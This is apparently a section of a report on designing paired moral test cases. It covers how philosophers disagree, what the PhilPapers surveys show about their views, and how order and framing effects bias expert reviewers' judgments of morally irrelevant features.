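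The weekday label passes the no-theory test in the original example, but weekdays can sometimes matter morally. Suppose the employee has promised to lend a friend the same $200 on Tuesday. The promise gives the employee a reason to keep the money that applies on Tuesday but not on Thursday. All four theories can account for this reason. It is probably too weak to outweigh a stranger's life, but it could easily outweigh a less urgent request. You might object that the promise matters here, not the day, and a similar objection is the best reply to the next argument.

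### Why a label may not carry over to another case

James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. He infers that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting someone die, other factors must explain the difference.

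Even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, the inference is doubtful. Kagan criticises it in *The additive fallacy* (1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it assumes that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. This would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum of fixed amounts, one for each factor. Killing would then add the same amount of wrongness in every case, so if it added nothing in the bathtub, it would add nothing anywhere.

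Kagan asks why we should add the factors instead of combining them in some other way, such as by multiplying. If killing someone doubles the weight of the harm to them, a harm of 50 counts as 100 when you cause it and 50 when you allow it. But if the victim is attacking you and you can survive only if they die, the harm to them may count for nothing, so doubling it makes no difference. Someone who tested only cases of self-defence would wrongly conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters.

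He also objects that one could describe a different pair of cases, again alike except that one person kills and the other lets someone die, in which the killing seems far worse. If that pair is as good as Rachels's, the same method proves both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

Outside ethics, the value of many things is not the sum of the values of their parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish.

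The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more general view called holism about reasons, which holds that a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but it may be no reason at all if you discover that the friend stole the book from a library.

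Dancy, in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, discusses a stranger example from Derek Parfit. Everyone in a population is very well off. Extra people are then added whose lives are worth living but less good, and no one in the original population is affected. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but says it does not make the outcome worse when it comes about in this way. Dancy considers how these claims could both be true. If they are, comparing the two populations would show no effect of inequality even though inequality is bad.

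A simpler example comes from John Horty. Heat is a reason not to go for a run and so is rain, but the two together may be a weaker reason because the rain makes the heat more bearable. Keeling proves that no simple sum can describe a stronger version, in which you ought to run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Let w₁ be the weight of heat and w₂ the weight of rain. Each weight is multiplied by 1 if the factor is present and by −1 if it is absent, and you ought to run if the total is at least zero. The weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

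- Hot and raining: w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- Hot and dry: w₁ − w₂ < 0
- Cool and raining: −w₁ + w₂ < 0
- Cool and dry: −w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives 0 < 0, which is impossible, so no weights will work. A tester who studied rain only on cool days would conclude that it counts against running, and one who studied it only on hot days would conclude the opposite.

The best reply is that the sum included the wrong reasons. Roger Crisp and others argue that only ultimate reasons, those that do not depend on more basic ones, have to add up. Heat and rain matter because they make running unpleasant, so once you know how unpleasant the run would be, you don't need to count the weather again. Likewise, in the example of the promise to the friend, the day matters only because of what the employee promised. Keeling, who rejects the additive model for another reason, accepts that examples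 like the weather do not refute it.

This may save the theory, but it doesn't help a benchmark builder much. Test writers vary details such as days, distances and jobs, which usually matter because of something else, if at all. Even if breaking a promise always counts against an act, a reviewer still has to check whether anyone in the new story has promised to do something on Tuesday.

Holism does not show that a feature's relevance changes often, though. In most stories about sick strangers, the day of the week makes no moral difference. A benchmark builder can reasonably reuse the label "irrelevant" for the weekday in similar stories, provided that somebody checks each new story for a detail that makes the day matter. This check is quick for weekdays but would take longer for a feature such as poverty, which affects what people need, what they can afford and how much choice they have.

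### Why an experiment cannot supply the label

Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, argues that research on moral judgment can show that some of our judgments are unreliable. One of his experiments used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen and the only way to stop it is to send a large stranger off a bridge into its path. He and his colleagues asked separate groups whether this was morally acceptable. When the agent pushed the stranger by hand, 31% said yes, and 33% did when the agent used a pole. But 59% said yes when the agent opened a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge, and 63% when the switch was somewhere else.

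Greene calls the difference personal force, which is roughly whether the agent pushes the victim with their own muscles. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, Greene (2010) argues that people's judgments about these cases depend strongly on personal force, that personal force is morally irrelevant to whether such acts are acceptable, and that the judgments are therefore at least somewhat unreliable.

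Greene was replying to the philosopher Selim Berker, whose *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) had criticised an earlier version of the argument that Greene and Singer both used. In that version, harm that is "up close and personal" triggers an emotional reaction, which leads people to deontological judgments (roughly, that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good). Greene and Singer argued that because closeness is morally irrelevant, those judgments deserve less trust than consequentialist ones. Berker's main objection was that calling closeness irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, which Greene and Singer reached by reflection alone, and that the brain scans did nothing to support it. He pointed out that the argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional".

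Greene agrees that the claim of irrelevance does not come from science, but he argues that the science is still useful. His example is research which found that the defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. We can conclude that some of those decisions are unfair only if we also believe that juries ought to ignore race. No experiment established that belief, but we would not know about the unfairness without the research.

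Both seem to be right about this. The experiment shows that a feature affects people's judgments, but calling the effect a mistake requires a moral premise. Greene adds that nearly everybody accepts his premise about personal force, whatever moral theory they prefer, so he is not simply assuming what his opponents deny.

In a paired moral test, the moral premise is the label that marks the varied feature as irrelevant. Running the model a thousand more times would make it more certain that the feature affects the verdict, but would not show whether the label is correct. A survey could usefully show that most people accept the label, but to treat their agreement as evidence that it is correct, the test's builder has to assume that people judge moral relevance well.

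Berker also noticed that a feature can seem irrelevant under one description and relevant under another. He accepts that it makes no moral difference whether you harm somebody with your bare hands or from a distance. But Greene's early studies sorted the dilemmas more technically, by whether the agent starts a new threat that causes serious bodily harm to someone, and that feature is much less obviously irrelevant. Berker accused Greene of using the technical description to sort the cases and the everyday one to argue that the difference between them didn't matter.

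Greene's later comparison between the pole and the trapdoor is a better answer than his earlier one because the cases are so similar. Participants might still have thought that pushing was less likely to work, so he and his colleagues measured what people expected to happen in the dilemmas and controlled for it. This reduced the difference between the footbridge case and the standard case of diverting the trolley with a switch by only about 10%.

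Descriptions can mislead reviewers of moral tests in the same way. In the pair about Anika and her relatives, a reviewer may approve the label without much thought if told that "her occupation" has changed, but is more likely to object if told that she has become "a trained nurse".

### What a reviewer's form has to ask

Three reviewers might assess the $200 distance pair on a form with a single box marked "irrelevant". The first thinks distance weakens the duty slightly, but ticks the box because the employee must pay either way. The second holds the same view, but leaves the box empty because the duty is weaker. The third agrees with Singer that distance has no weight, and ticks the box. Their answers therefore don't show which of them agree about distance.

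A better form would describe the varied feature in plain words, explain how the benchmark will score the model's answers, and ask separate questions:

- Should the verdict be the same in both versions, as they are written?
- Does the feature make any reason stronger or weaker, even slightly?
- Is there a serious moral view on which the feature counts in this case? If so, which one?
- What change to the story would make you answer differently?

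A reviewer's tick can support only the claim that the reviewer had in mind, whatever the instructions were. A later section describes the instructions that reviewers received.

A benchmark that compares verdicts needs only the reviewer's answer to the question about verdicts, while one that compares ratings also needs the answer about strength. If the reviewer names another moral view, the builder can look it up. A builder who works from templates can learn how far the approval extends from the answer about changes to the story.

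The form should also let reviewers say they are unsure, since a forced answer to a disputed question would look like a confident one.

A reviewer's answers can help the builder repair a pair as well as reject it. If a reviewer says that the verdict stays the same at $200 but notes that distance matters morally on Kamm's view, the builder could lower the price to $1. Someone who thinks distance weakens the duty would probably still say that the employee must pay $1 to save a life 10,000 kilometres away, so a test that compares verdicts could keep the pair without taking a side on whether distance matters.

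## How far moral philosophers agree with one another

A reviewer who must name every serious moral view on which a feature matters needs to know roughly what other philosophers believe. The benchmark builder needs to know this too, because an ethicist's approval means less if many equally qualified people would have refused it. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of ethicists to approve or reject labels marking features as morally irrelevant. The closest substitute is a pair of surveys run through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

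### Who answered, and what counted as an answer

Bourget and Chalmers ran the first survey in 2009 and describe it in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, mostly in the United States and Britain, and 931 people (47%) completed it. The main published percentages come from these 931, although anyone could take the survey and PhilPapers counts 3,226 respondents in all. Only five of the 30 questions were about ethics. Nearly all the departments were strong in analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking universities, so the results are a poor guide to what philosophers in other traditions think.

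The second survey, in 2020, went to 7,685 philosophers who worked in philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, or elsewhere if they had published in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) finished it. Everyone received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60, and could volunteer to answer more. Abortion and capital punishment were among the 60, so their percentages are based on about 1,100 answers each, compared with about 1,700 for the trolley cases.

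The survey's response rate was 23%, so the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely to respond, but correcting for gender and specialism changed few results by more than three percentage points. The correction could not account for unrecorded traits, such as a dislike of multiple-choice questions about philosophy.

Respondents could "accept" a view or "lean toward" it, and the published totals add the two together. "Other" covers nearly everyone else, including people who were undecided, found the question unclear or held an unlisted view. In 2009 it also included people who skipped a question or said they didn't know the topic well enough. The main 2020 percentages exclude those people and count anyone who endorsed two answers under both.

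These choices greatly affect the results on moral theories. In 2020, 37.0% of respondents endorsed virtue ethics, but only 25.0% endorsed it alone. In 2009, deontology was the most popular theory at 25.9%, but fewer than half of those respondents accepted it outright rather than leaning toward it. Across the three theories, about 25% of philosophers accepted one, 43% leaned toward one and 32% gave some other answer. A reviewer who only leans toward consequentialism may approve the same labels as a committed consequentialist while thinking that another theory could well be right.

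### Theories divide philosophers more than some verdicts do

The table gives the 2020 results for seven questions. Moral realism is roughly the view that moral facts exist independently of what anybody thinks. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, which Greene used in his experiments, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Some rows add up to more than 100% because people could endorse several answers.

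| Question | Most popular answer | Alternatives | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics 37.0% | Deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1% | Anti-realism 26.1% | 11.8% |
| Switch case | Switch 63.4% | Don't switch 13.3% | 23.4% |
| Footbridge case | Don't push 56.0% | Push 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Eating animals | Permissible 48.0% | Animal products only 26.5%, neither 18.4% | 9.9% |
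| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible 81.7% | Impermissible 13.1% | 5.4% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1% | Permissible 17.7% | 7.1% |

No moral theory comes close to a majority. A builder deciding which theories are "major" enough to count in the no-theory claim can therefore hardly leave out any of these three. Contractualism was not on the list, so its supporters presumably chose deontology or "other". About 15% of respondents endorsed more than one theory, and a few dozen wrote in that they were pluralists or particularists.

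Philosophers agree much more about abortion and capital punishment than about moral theories. This is possible because people with different theories can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A consequentialist might oppose executions because they deter few murders, and a deontologist because the state will sometimes kill an innocent person. Similarly, two reviewers who disagree about the foundations of ethics may approve nearly all of the same labels. The three-way split over theories is therefore weak evidence that they would disagree about a given label.

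The answers on eating meat, however, are a reason not to expect too much convergence. Philosophers remain almost evenly divided on the question after fifty years of argument, even though the relevant facts are widely available.

Another question from the 2020 survey bears on whether a label approved for one story can be reused in the next. Moral particularists, most famously Dancy, deny that morality depends on general principles. About 34% of respondents favoured particularism and 55% generalism, the opposing view. A particularist could agree that distance is irrelevant in the $200 case but would be reluctant to approve a template. A generalist would still have to check each new story for details such as a promise about Tuesday.

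### Specialists, and changes since 2009

Most respondents to these surveys are not ethicists. A benchmark builder is unlikely to hire metaphysicians or philosophers of language as reviewers, so the ethicists' answers deserve more attention.

In the 2009 survey, 139 respondents listed normative ethics, the study of which acts are right and why, among their specialisms. Bourget and Chalmers compared them with everyone else after removing the "other" answers. Half of the specialists (50.1%) favoured deontology, against 36.1% of other philosophers, and 17.3% favoured virtue ethics, against 28.7%. About a third of each group favoured consequentialism. Specialists were therefore somewhat more concentrated on one theory, but half of them still favoured a different one. Moral realism and the switch case are not among the questions on which specialists differed from others by more than the average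 of nine percentage points.

In a 2020 survey, 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics thought eating meat was impermissible, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. An earlier survey by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues found a wider gap, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rating meat-eating negatively. In both surveys, a large minority of ethicists disagreed with the rest.

When specialists and other philosophers disagree, the difference may not come from the specialists' careful study. In 2020, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The arguments might have persuaded the specialists, but it seems much more likely that believers are drawn to the subject. Deontologists may similarly be drawn to normative ethics, and we cannot tell from a survey taken at one time how much of the gap comes from study.

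Across all 30 questions in 2009, specialists were also slightly more likely than non-specialists to reject the choice they were offered (15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2%). This suggests that a benchmark review form with only "approve" and "reject" may frustrate the reviewers who know most about the feature in question.

The 2020 analysis measured change since 2009 by using 648 respondents from departments like those in the first survey and counting answers the same way. Support for deontology fell from 25.9% to 22.5% and for consequentialism from 23.6% to 21.3%, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2%. Moral realism rose from 56.4% to 59.9%. None of these changes is large, so a benchmark builder who relied on the 2009 figures in 2020 would still have been roughly right.

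The analysis also covered people who took both surveys. Their largest shift on any question was in the switch case, where the share who would switch fell from 74.8% to 67.4% and the share who would not rose from 6.2% to 10.7%. Some of them may have changed their minds. The footbridge question may also have contributed, because it was not in the 2009 survey and philosophers who see that case first are less willing to switch (see the next section). The small shifts on most other questions do not prove that individuals gave stable answers. If 50 people had moved from deontology to consequentialism and another 50 had moved the other way, the totals would have stayed the same.

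### The trolley cases read as a paired case

In both the switch and footbridge trolley cases, one person's death saves five. A consequentialist benchmark builder might pair them and label their differences morally irrelevant. A philosopher who would divert the trolley but not push someone in front of it would then fail the pair, because that answer treats some difference as relevant.

If 63.4% of respondents would switch and 56.0% would not push, the share who would switch but not push could be anywhere from 19.4% to 56.0%. A separate analysis of question order allows a much better estimate, because it gives the share of switchers among those who would push and among those who would not.

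Of the 1,357 people who took a side on the footbridge case, 975 (72%) would not push. Of those 975, among the ones who also took a side on the switch case, 67% would switch if they had seen the footbridge case first and 84% if they had seen it second, an average of about 75%. Multiplying 72% by 75% gives about 54% who would switch but not push. The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table, which covers only people who took a side on both cases.

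| | Would push | Would not push |
|---|---|---|
| Would switch | 28% | 54% |
| Would not switch | Under 1% | 18% |

These estimates assume that about equally many people saw each order and that people who took a side on only one case resemble the rest. The table implies that 82% of people who took a side on the switch case would switch, which is close to the actual figure of 83%.

If a benchmark labelled the differences between these cases irrelevant, slightly more than half of the philosophers with a view on both would fail the pair. The 28% who would save the five in both cases and the 18% who would do so in neither would all pass, despite holding opposite views.

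The data do not show which difference the 54% had in mind. Pushing the man involves physical force, which Greene thinks is morally irrelevant. It also uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. A philosopher could object to using the man as a means and still agree with Greene about force. Others may have doubted that one man's body would stop a trolley. Because so many features change at once, this is a bad paired case, and an ethicist's approval of it would need to cover all of them.

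The wording is another problem. Respondents had to answer a one-line question about what one "ought" to do. Anyone who thought switching was permissible but not required had no obvious answer to choose, which may help explain why 23.4% chose "other". The 18% who would do neither might also think that pushing is much worse than switching, so they could accept the same-verdict claim about the pair while rejecting the same-strength claim. The breakdown also covers philosophers in general, and ethicists might have answered differently.

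### What predicts a philosopher's answers

Agreement among philosophers is less impressive if it comes from something they share other than good judgment. In the 2020 survey, the correlation between believing in God and thinking abortion permissible was −0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Only 18.9% of respondents were theists, so the 82% majority on abortion probably depends largely on how few philosophers are religious. A panel with more believers would probably divide more evenly.

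Other differences between groups are much smaller. In 2009, philosophers working in Australasia leaned slightly toward consequentialism and those in the United States toward deontology, with correlations of about 0.13. This difference alone gives a benchmark builder little reason to avoid recruiting all the reviewers from one country.

A philosopher's moral theory gives some indication of how they will judge a case. In their 2009 survey of philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of 0.284 between favouring consequentialism and willingness to switch in the trolley case. Most of the respondents were not ethicists, and theory may have a stronger or weaker influence on applied questions, such as those in medicine. Still, if two reviewers share a theory, their agreement about an item may partly reflect that theory, and a reviewer with a different one might have objected.

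Personality could also play a part. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz tested this in 2011 on a question about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely and be morally responsible even if earlier events determine everything they do. Previous studies of laypeople had found that extraverts were more inclined to hold this view. The researchers gave German participants a personality questionnaire and a description of a determined world, and asked how far they agreed that a person in it acts freely. They measured expertise with ten true-or-false statements about the free will debate, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each mistake.

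People who knew more were less inclined toward compatibilism, and knowledge explained about 9% of the variation in judgments. Warmth, one component of extraversion, explained about another 5% after the researchers controlled for knowledge. Warmth appeared to be about as strongly related to judgments among people who knew a lot as among people who knew little. If that is right, studying a question may change a person's view of it without removing the influence of temperament.

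The evidence that these people are experts is thin, however. They appear to have averaged only 1.5 out of 10 on the test, lower than the 2.9 averaged by a separate group of philosophy graduate students. Some of the statements also tested general philosophical knowledge, including one about the trolley problem. A regression can estimate the effect of personality at high levels of knowledge, but the estimate is unreliable if few participants reached those levels.

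Even if the 5% figure is accurate, it is a small share of the variation, and judgments about free will differ from judgments about whether distance affects a duty to help. The study therefore does not show that personality explains much of the disagreement among ethicists, but it does give benchmark builders a reason to consider whether two reviewers agree because they have similar personalities.

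### How well philosophers know their colleagues' views

A reviewer may defend an irrelevance label by saying that no ethicist would think the feature matters. Bourget and Chalmers collected some evidence on how accurate claims about what other philosophers think are. Alongside the 2009 survey, they asked philosophers to predict its results, and 216 members of the invited departments did so. Bourget and Chalmers then removed the "other" answers and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

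The average prediction was wrong by about 15 percentage points. On a question with two answers, that is like predicting an even split when the result was 65 to 35. The table compares the average predictions with the results on the questions closest to ethics. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments express beliefs.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in the trolley case | 70.5% | 89.9% |
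| Cognitivism | 60.1% | 79.5% |
| Moral realism | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| Deontology | 34.4% | 38.3% |
| Consequentialism | 41.5% | 34.9% |

Philosophers expected consequentialism to be the most popular moral theory, but deontology was. More often, they underestimated the size of majorities. For example, they thought that about 30% of their colleagues who took a side on the trolley problem would oppose switching, but only 10% did. They also underestimated support for their own views by an average of 2.5 percentage points, so there is no sign that they generally assumed other philosophers agreed with them.

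Philosophers' tendency to underestimate consensus is mildly encouraging for ethicist review. If they habitually exaggerated it, a benchmark builder would have to discount every claim that a label is uncontroversial. But some of the underestimation may come from guesswork, because people who have no idea how a vote went often guess something near the middle. There were also exceptions, such as aesthetic value, which philosophers predicted a 68% majority would call subjective when only 46% did.

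Saying that no ethicist holds a view is also riskier than estimating how many do. A reviewer could be right that 95% of ethicists would approve a label and still be wrong to say that nobody would reject it. Singer, who had worked on duties to distant strangers for decades, made this kind of mistake when he overlooked Kamm's article. A builder should read "no ethicist would think this matters" as "I don't know of one who does", and should search the literature before publishing anything stronger.

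### From contested questions to ordinary features

The main limit of this evidence is that the surveys mostly cover questions philosophers argue about. Bourget and Chalmers chose widely discussed topics, and people rarely discuss at length what they all agree on. Ethicists may therefore disagree much less often about the features in a typical benchmark than philosophers do about moral theories or the footbridge case.

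One question in the 2020 survey suggests how philosophers might answer an easy item. When asked which kinds of beings are conscious, 95.1% of respondents endorsed adult humans, and only two out of more than a thousand rejected them. Most of the rest gave no clear answer on that option or objected to the question. A survey asking whether the day of the week affects a duty to save a stranger would presumably have similar results, with hardly anyone saying that it does and a few people objecting to the wording.

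Philosophers would agree less about physical distance, since Kamm and Singer both have supporters, but the surveys had no question about it. They also had no questions about features that are neither famously disputed nor obviously trivial, such as Anika's job as a nurse. A benchmark builder cannot estimate agreement about those features from the share of philosophers who are deontologists, and would have to ask several ethicists about the pairs themselves.

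## Order and framing effects in philosophers' judgments

Asking several ethicists about a pair helps only if they respond to the pair itself and not to the order or wording in which they read it. Researchers have tested professional philosophers for such effects since about 2011. They typically show two groups the same cases in different orders or wordings and compare the answers. Some effects are large, and some have disappeared on retesting. Most experiments used famous cases that psychologists already knew to produce unstable judgments, so the results are better evidence about disputed labels than about the weekday pair.

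### When the footbridge case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared three groups of online participants: philosophers with a master's degree or doctorate, academics with advanced degrees in other fields, and people with no advanced degree. They all judged trolley problems, such as the switch and footbridge cases. They also judged cases of moral luck, where two people do the same thing, such as driving drunk, but only one of them kills somebody. Other cases contrasted doing harm, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person, with failing to help, such as refusing to give them your own.

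All three groups showed order effects of about the same size. In the trolley problems, people judge pushing the man harshly whatever they have just read, but their view of the switch case changes more easily. People who start with the switch case tend to rate it fairly mildly and then rate pushing as worse, while those who have just condemned pushing are more likely to rate the switch as equally bad. Kauppinen gives the figures for philosophers in a later reply, *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* When the switch case came first, 54% rated the two acts as equally bad, and when the footbridge case came first, 73% did.

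Equal ratings are the closest measure in these experiments to approval of an irrelevance label. A person who rates both versions the same treats the differences between them as irrelevant to how bad the act is, which is roughly the same-strength claim. If a benchmark builder had counted equal ratings as approvals, merely swapping the order of the two cases would have raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points.

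Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles. One question was whether using a person's death as a means of saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving several. They counted "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect. Everyone had by then read the same cases, and only the order differed, but 62% of the philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first.

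The gap widens when we also account for the order of the moral luck cases. According to Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, about two-thirds of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one combination of orders and less than a third after the opposite combination. This is strange, because the doctrine has nothing to do with luck. It would also be a concern for a reviewer working through a long list of pairs, since it suggests that one pair can affect the judgment of an unrelated one.

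The order of the cases also changed philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about acts and omissions. Among the other participants, the pattern was reversed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that philosophers are unusually good at finding principles to support their reactions, including reactions produced by the order of the cases. Because the results were inconsistent, they needed to be replicated before anyone relied on them.

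### Reflection, specialism and stable opinions

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman published a larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They emailed members of American university departments that they had not contacted before. They analysed answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

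Each participant saw the switch case and one of two others. In the "push" case, the agent pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of a runaway boxcar. In the "drop" case, the agent pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

Half of the participants received extra instructions to think of arguments on both sides and consider how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. They then had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared. They spent about twice as long on the cases as the other participants did, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

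Across all participants, the average rating of the switch case rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. Ratings of the other two cases fell, but by less, from 5.5 to 5.2 for pushing and from 4.8 to 4.3 for dropping. These shifts changed how often people gave both acts the same rating, as the table shows.

| Participants and cases | Rated equal, switch case first | Rated equal, switch case second |
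|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2012 study | 54% | 73% |
| All participants, 2015, push and switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, 2015, drop and switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics, 2015, both pairs | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, 2015, both pairs | 42% | 52% |

The ethics professors, whom a benchmark builder would most like to hire, shifted by 30 percentage points, so at least 30% of them would have answered differently in the other order, and more if the order pushed some of them the opposite way. The figure is imprecise because only 99 of them gave usable answers. If about half saw each order, the margin of error is around 18 points either way. They shifted more than other philosophers did, but the difference could be due to chance, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into it because they made so many comparisons.

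Instructions to reflect made people less likely to rate the two acts equally (39% did, compared with 54% without the instructions) but did not detectably reduce the order effect. The researchers also did not find smaller effects among the 77% of philosophers who already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the 20% who claimed expertise on them or the 40% who said their opinion had been stable before the experiment.

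Schwitzgebel and Cushman's conclusion that philosophers were no less affected than other academics is a little too strong for this measure. If about equally many people saw each order, the published figures imply a shift of roughly 14 points among all philosophers and 27 points among the rest. They report this difference as a nonsignificant trend (p = 0.08). Philosophical training may therefore offer some protection that the study was too small to confirm, although no such protection appeared in the ratings of individual cases.

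The earlier result about principles did not replicate. In the new experiment, 59% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. The two experiments differed in several ways, including which other cases people read, and only 66 philosophers took the new one under conditions close to those of the original. The estimate for those 66 was too imprecise to rule out either the original 16-point effect or no effect.

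But another result is a reason not to dismiss the problem. Participants also compared harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way with harming someone less directly. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read the drop case said personal harm was morally better, compared with 22% of those who had read the push case. The case they had just read apparently affected their general judgment about personal harm.

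### Lives saved and lives lost

Philosophers who give different answers because of an order effect have at least read something different beforehand. When only the wording changes, it is harder to see how both answers could be right.

The best-known example of a framing effect is the "Asian disease" problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Some participants read that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Others read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A. A second story, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure.

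When the options mentioned deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options mentioned lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%, so the wording affected philosophers slightly more, though this difference was well within the range of chance. Again the reflection instructions made no detectable difference, and philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention earlier research in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing effects than college students were.

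The experts may have been responding sensibly to a difference in meaning. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the safe option is better when the wording is about saving. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second story each person read, because both stories used the same two wordings. But answers to the second story, which always had the opposite wording from the first, were closer to an even split. They also thought that people who knew the problem would realise the numbers were meant to be exact. These are decent replies, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman concede that some other rational explanation might exist.

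### Imagining yourself at the switch

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether moral judgments change when the agent is "you" rather than someone else. At a philosophy conference in 2011, they gave 62 philosophers with doctorates a story by Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release the others if a visitor kills one of them. The visitor was "you" in one version and a man called Jim in the other. When the visitor was "you", 36% of the philosophers said there was an obligation to shoot, compared with 9% when it was Jim. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% saying there was an obligation when the visitor was "you" and 53% when it was Jim.

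A switch case gave a similar result. Of 49 philosophers, 89% thought it permissible for "you" to throw the switch and 64% thought it permissible for "John". In an earlier study of undergraduates by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, 65% thought it permissible for "you" and 90% for "John".

With 25 to 30 philosophers in each group, these large gaps come from only six to eight people. A further experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich apparently found the effect again, and found that a smell of Lysol cleaner influenced philosophers about as much as other people. But Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested for the difference between "you" and a third person in a study designed to detect it reliably, and found no significant effect in philosophers or laypeople. They say in a Daily Nous post that it is probably not a real effect in either group, and point to another failed replication. A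 benchmark builder should give the original result little weight.

Even a reliable difference would not clearly have shown bias. Kauppinen cites Joanna Demaree-Cotton's objection that philosophers know morally relevant facts about themselves that they do not know about a barely described stranger. Tobia and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that its supporters would need to show that philosophers' beliefs about themselves are true. The same dispute could arise over the dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold in the third person.

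### Options nobody has to take

In an experiment that Kauppinen describes, Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer gave professional ethicists a more complicated footbridge problem called Six Options. A train is about to kill nine people. The agent can let them die or stop the train by pushing one worker, dropping two workers through a trapdoor, or redirecting other trains, which would kill three or four people.

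Of the ethicists who first saw the ordinary footbridge case, with nine people on the track, 32% thought pushing was acceptable. Of those who saw Six Options first, 49% thought pushing was acceptable in that case and 55% in the ordinary case. Reading about the extra options first seems to have raised approval in the ordinary case by 23 points.

Kauppinen's plausible explanation is that the option of dropping two people makes pushing one look good by comparison, because it is similar but worse. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy. He adds that he could work out the right answer to Six Options only by reasoning explicitly from simpler pairs, and that most ethicists sensibly refuse to have immediate opinions about such cases. If a benchmark builder adds an option to a case, even one that no sensible person would choose, reviewers may therefore judge the remaining options differently.

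### Five effects in one experiment

Horvath and Wiegmann wanted to know whether philosophers are biased generally or only in particular ways. In a preregistered study, they gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios. Each scenario had one version expected to raise agreement with a moral claim and another expected to lower it.

In one scenario, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but this will bring the shark toward a fisherman. Half of the participants read that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". The other half read that he should make them, which will result in the fisherman being killed. The remaining scenarios adapted the disease problem, the decoy effect, the contrast between "you" and another person, and a finding about how people sort gains and losses into separate mental accounts.

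With all five combined, the wording or set-up significantly affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. The table shows which individual effects were significant on a strict test and on a more lenient one that counted only shifts in the predicted direction.

| Scenario | Moral philosophers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Saved or killed (the shark) | Not significant | Significant |
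| Disease problem | Significant (p = 0.006) | Significant |
| Mental accounting | Lenient test only | Lenient test only |
| "You" or another person | Not significant | Not significant |
| Decoy option | Lenient test only | Lenient test only |

Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers had a genuine advantage in the shark case. They may be right, but finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other does not establish that the groups differ. Both might have shifted by similar amounts, with only one shift reaching significance. In the comments below the post, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark case result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, though he expected it to replicate.

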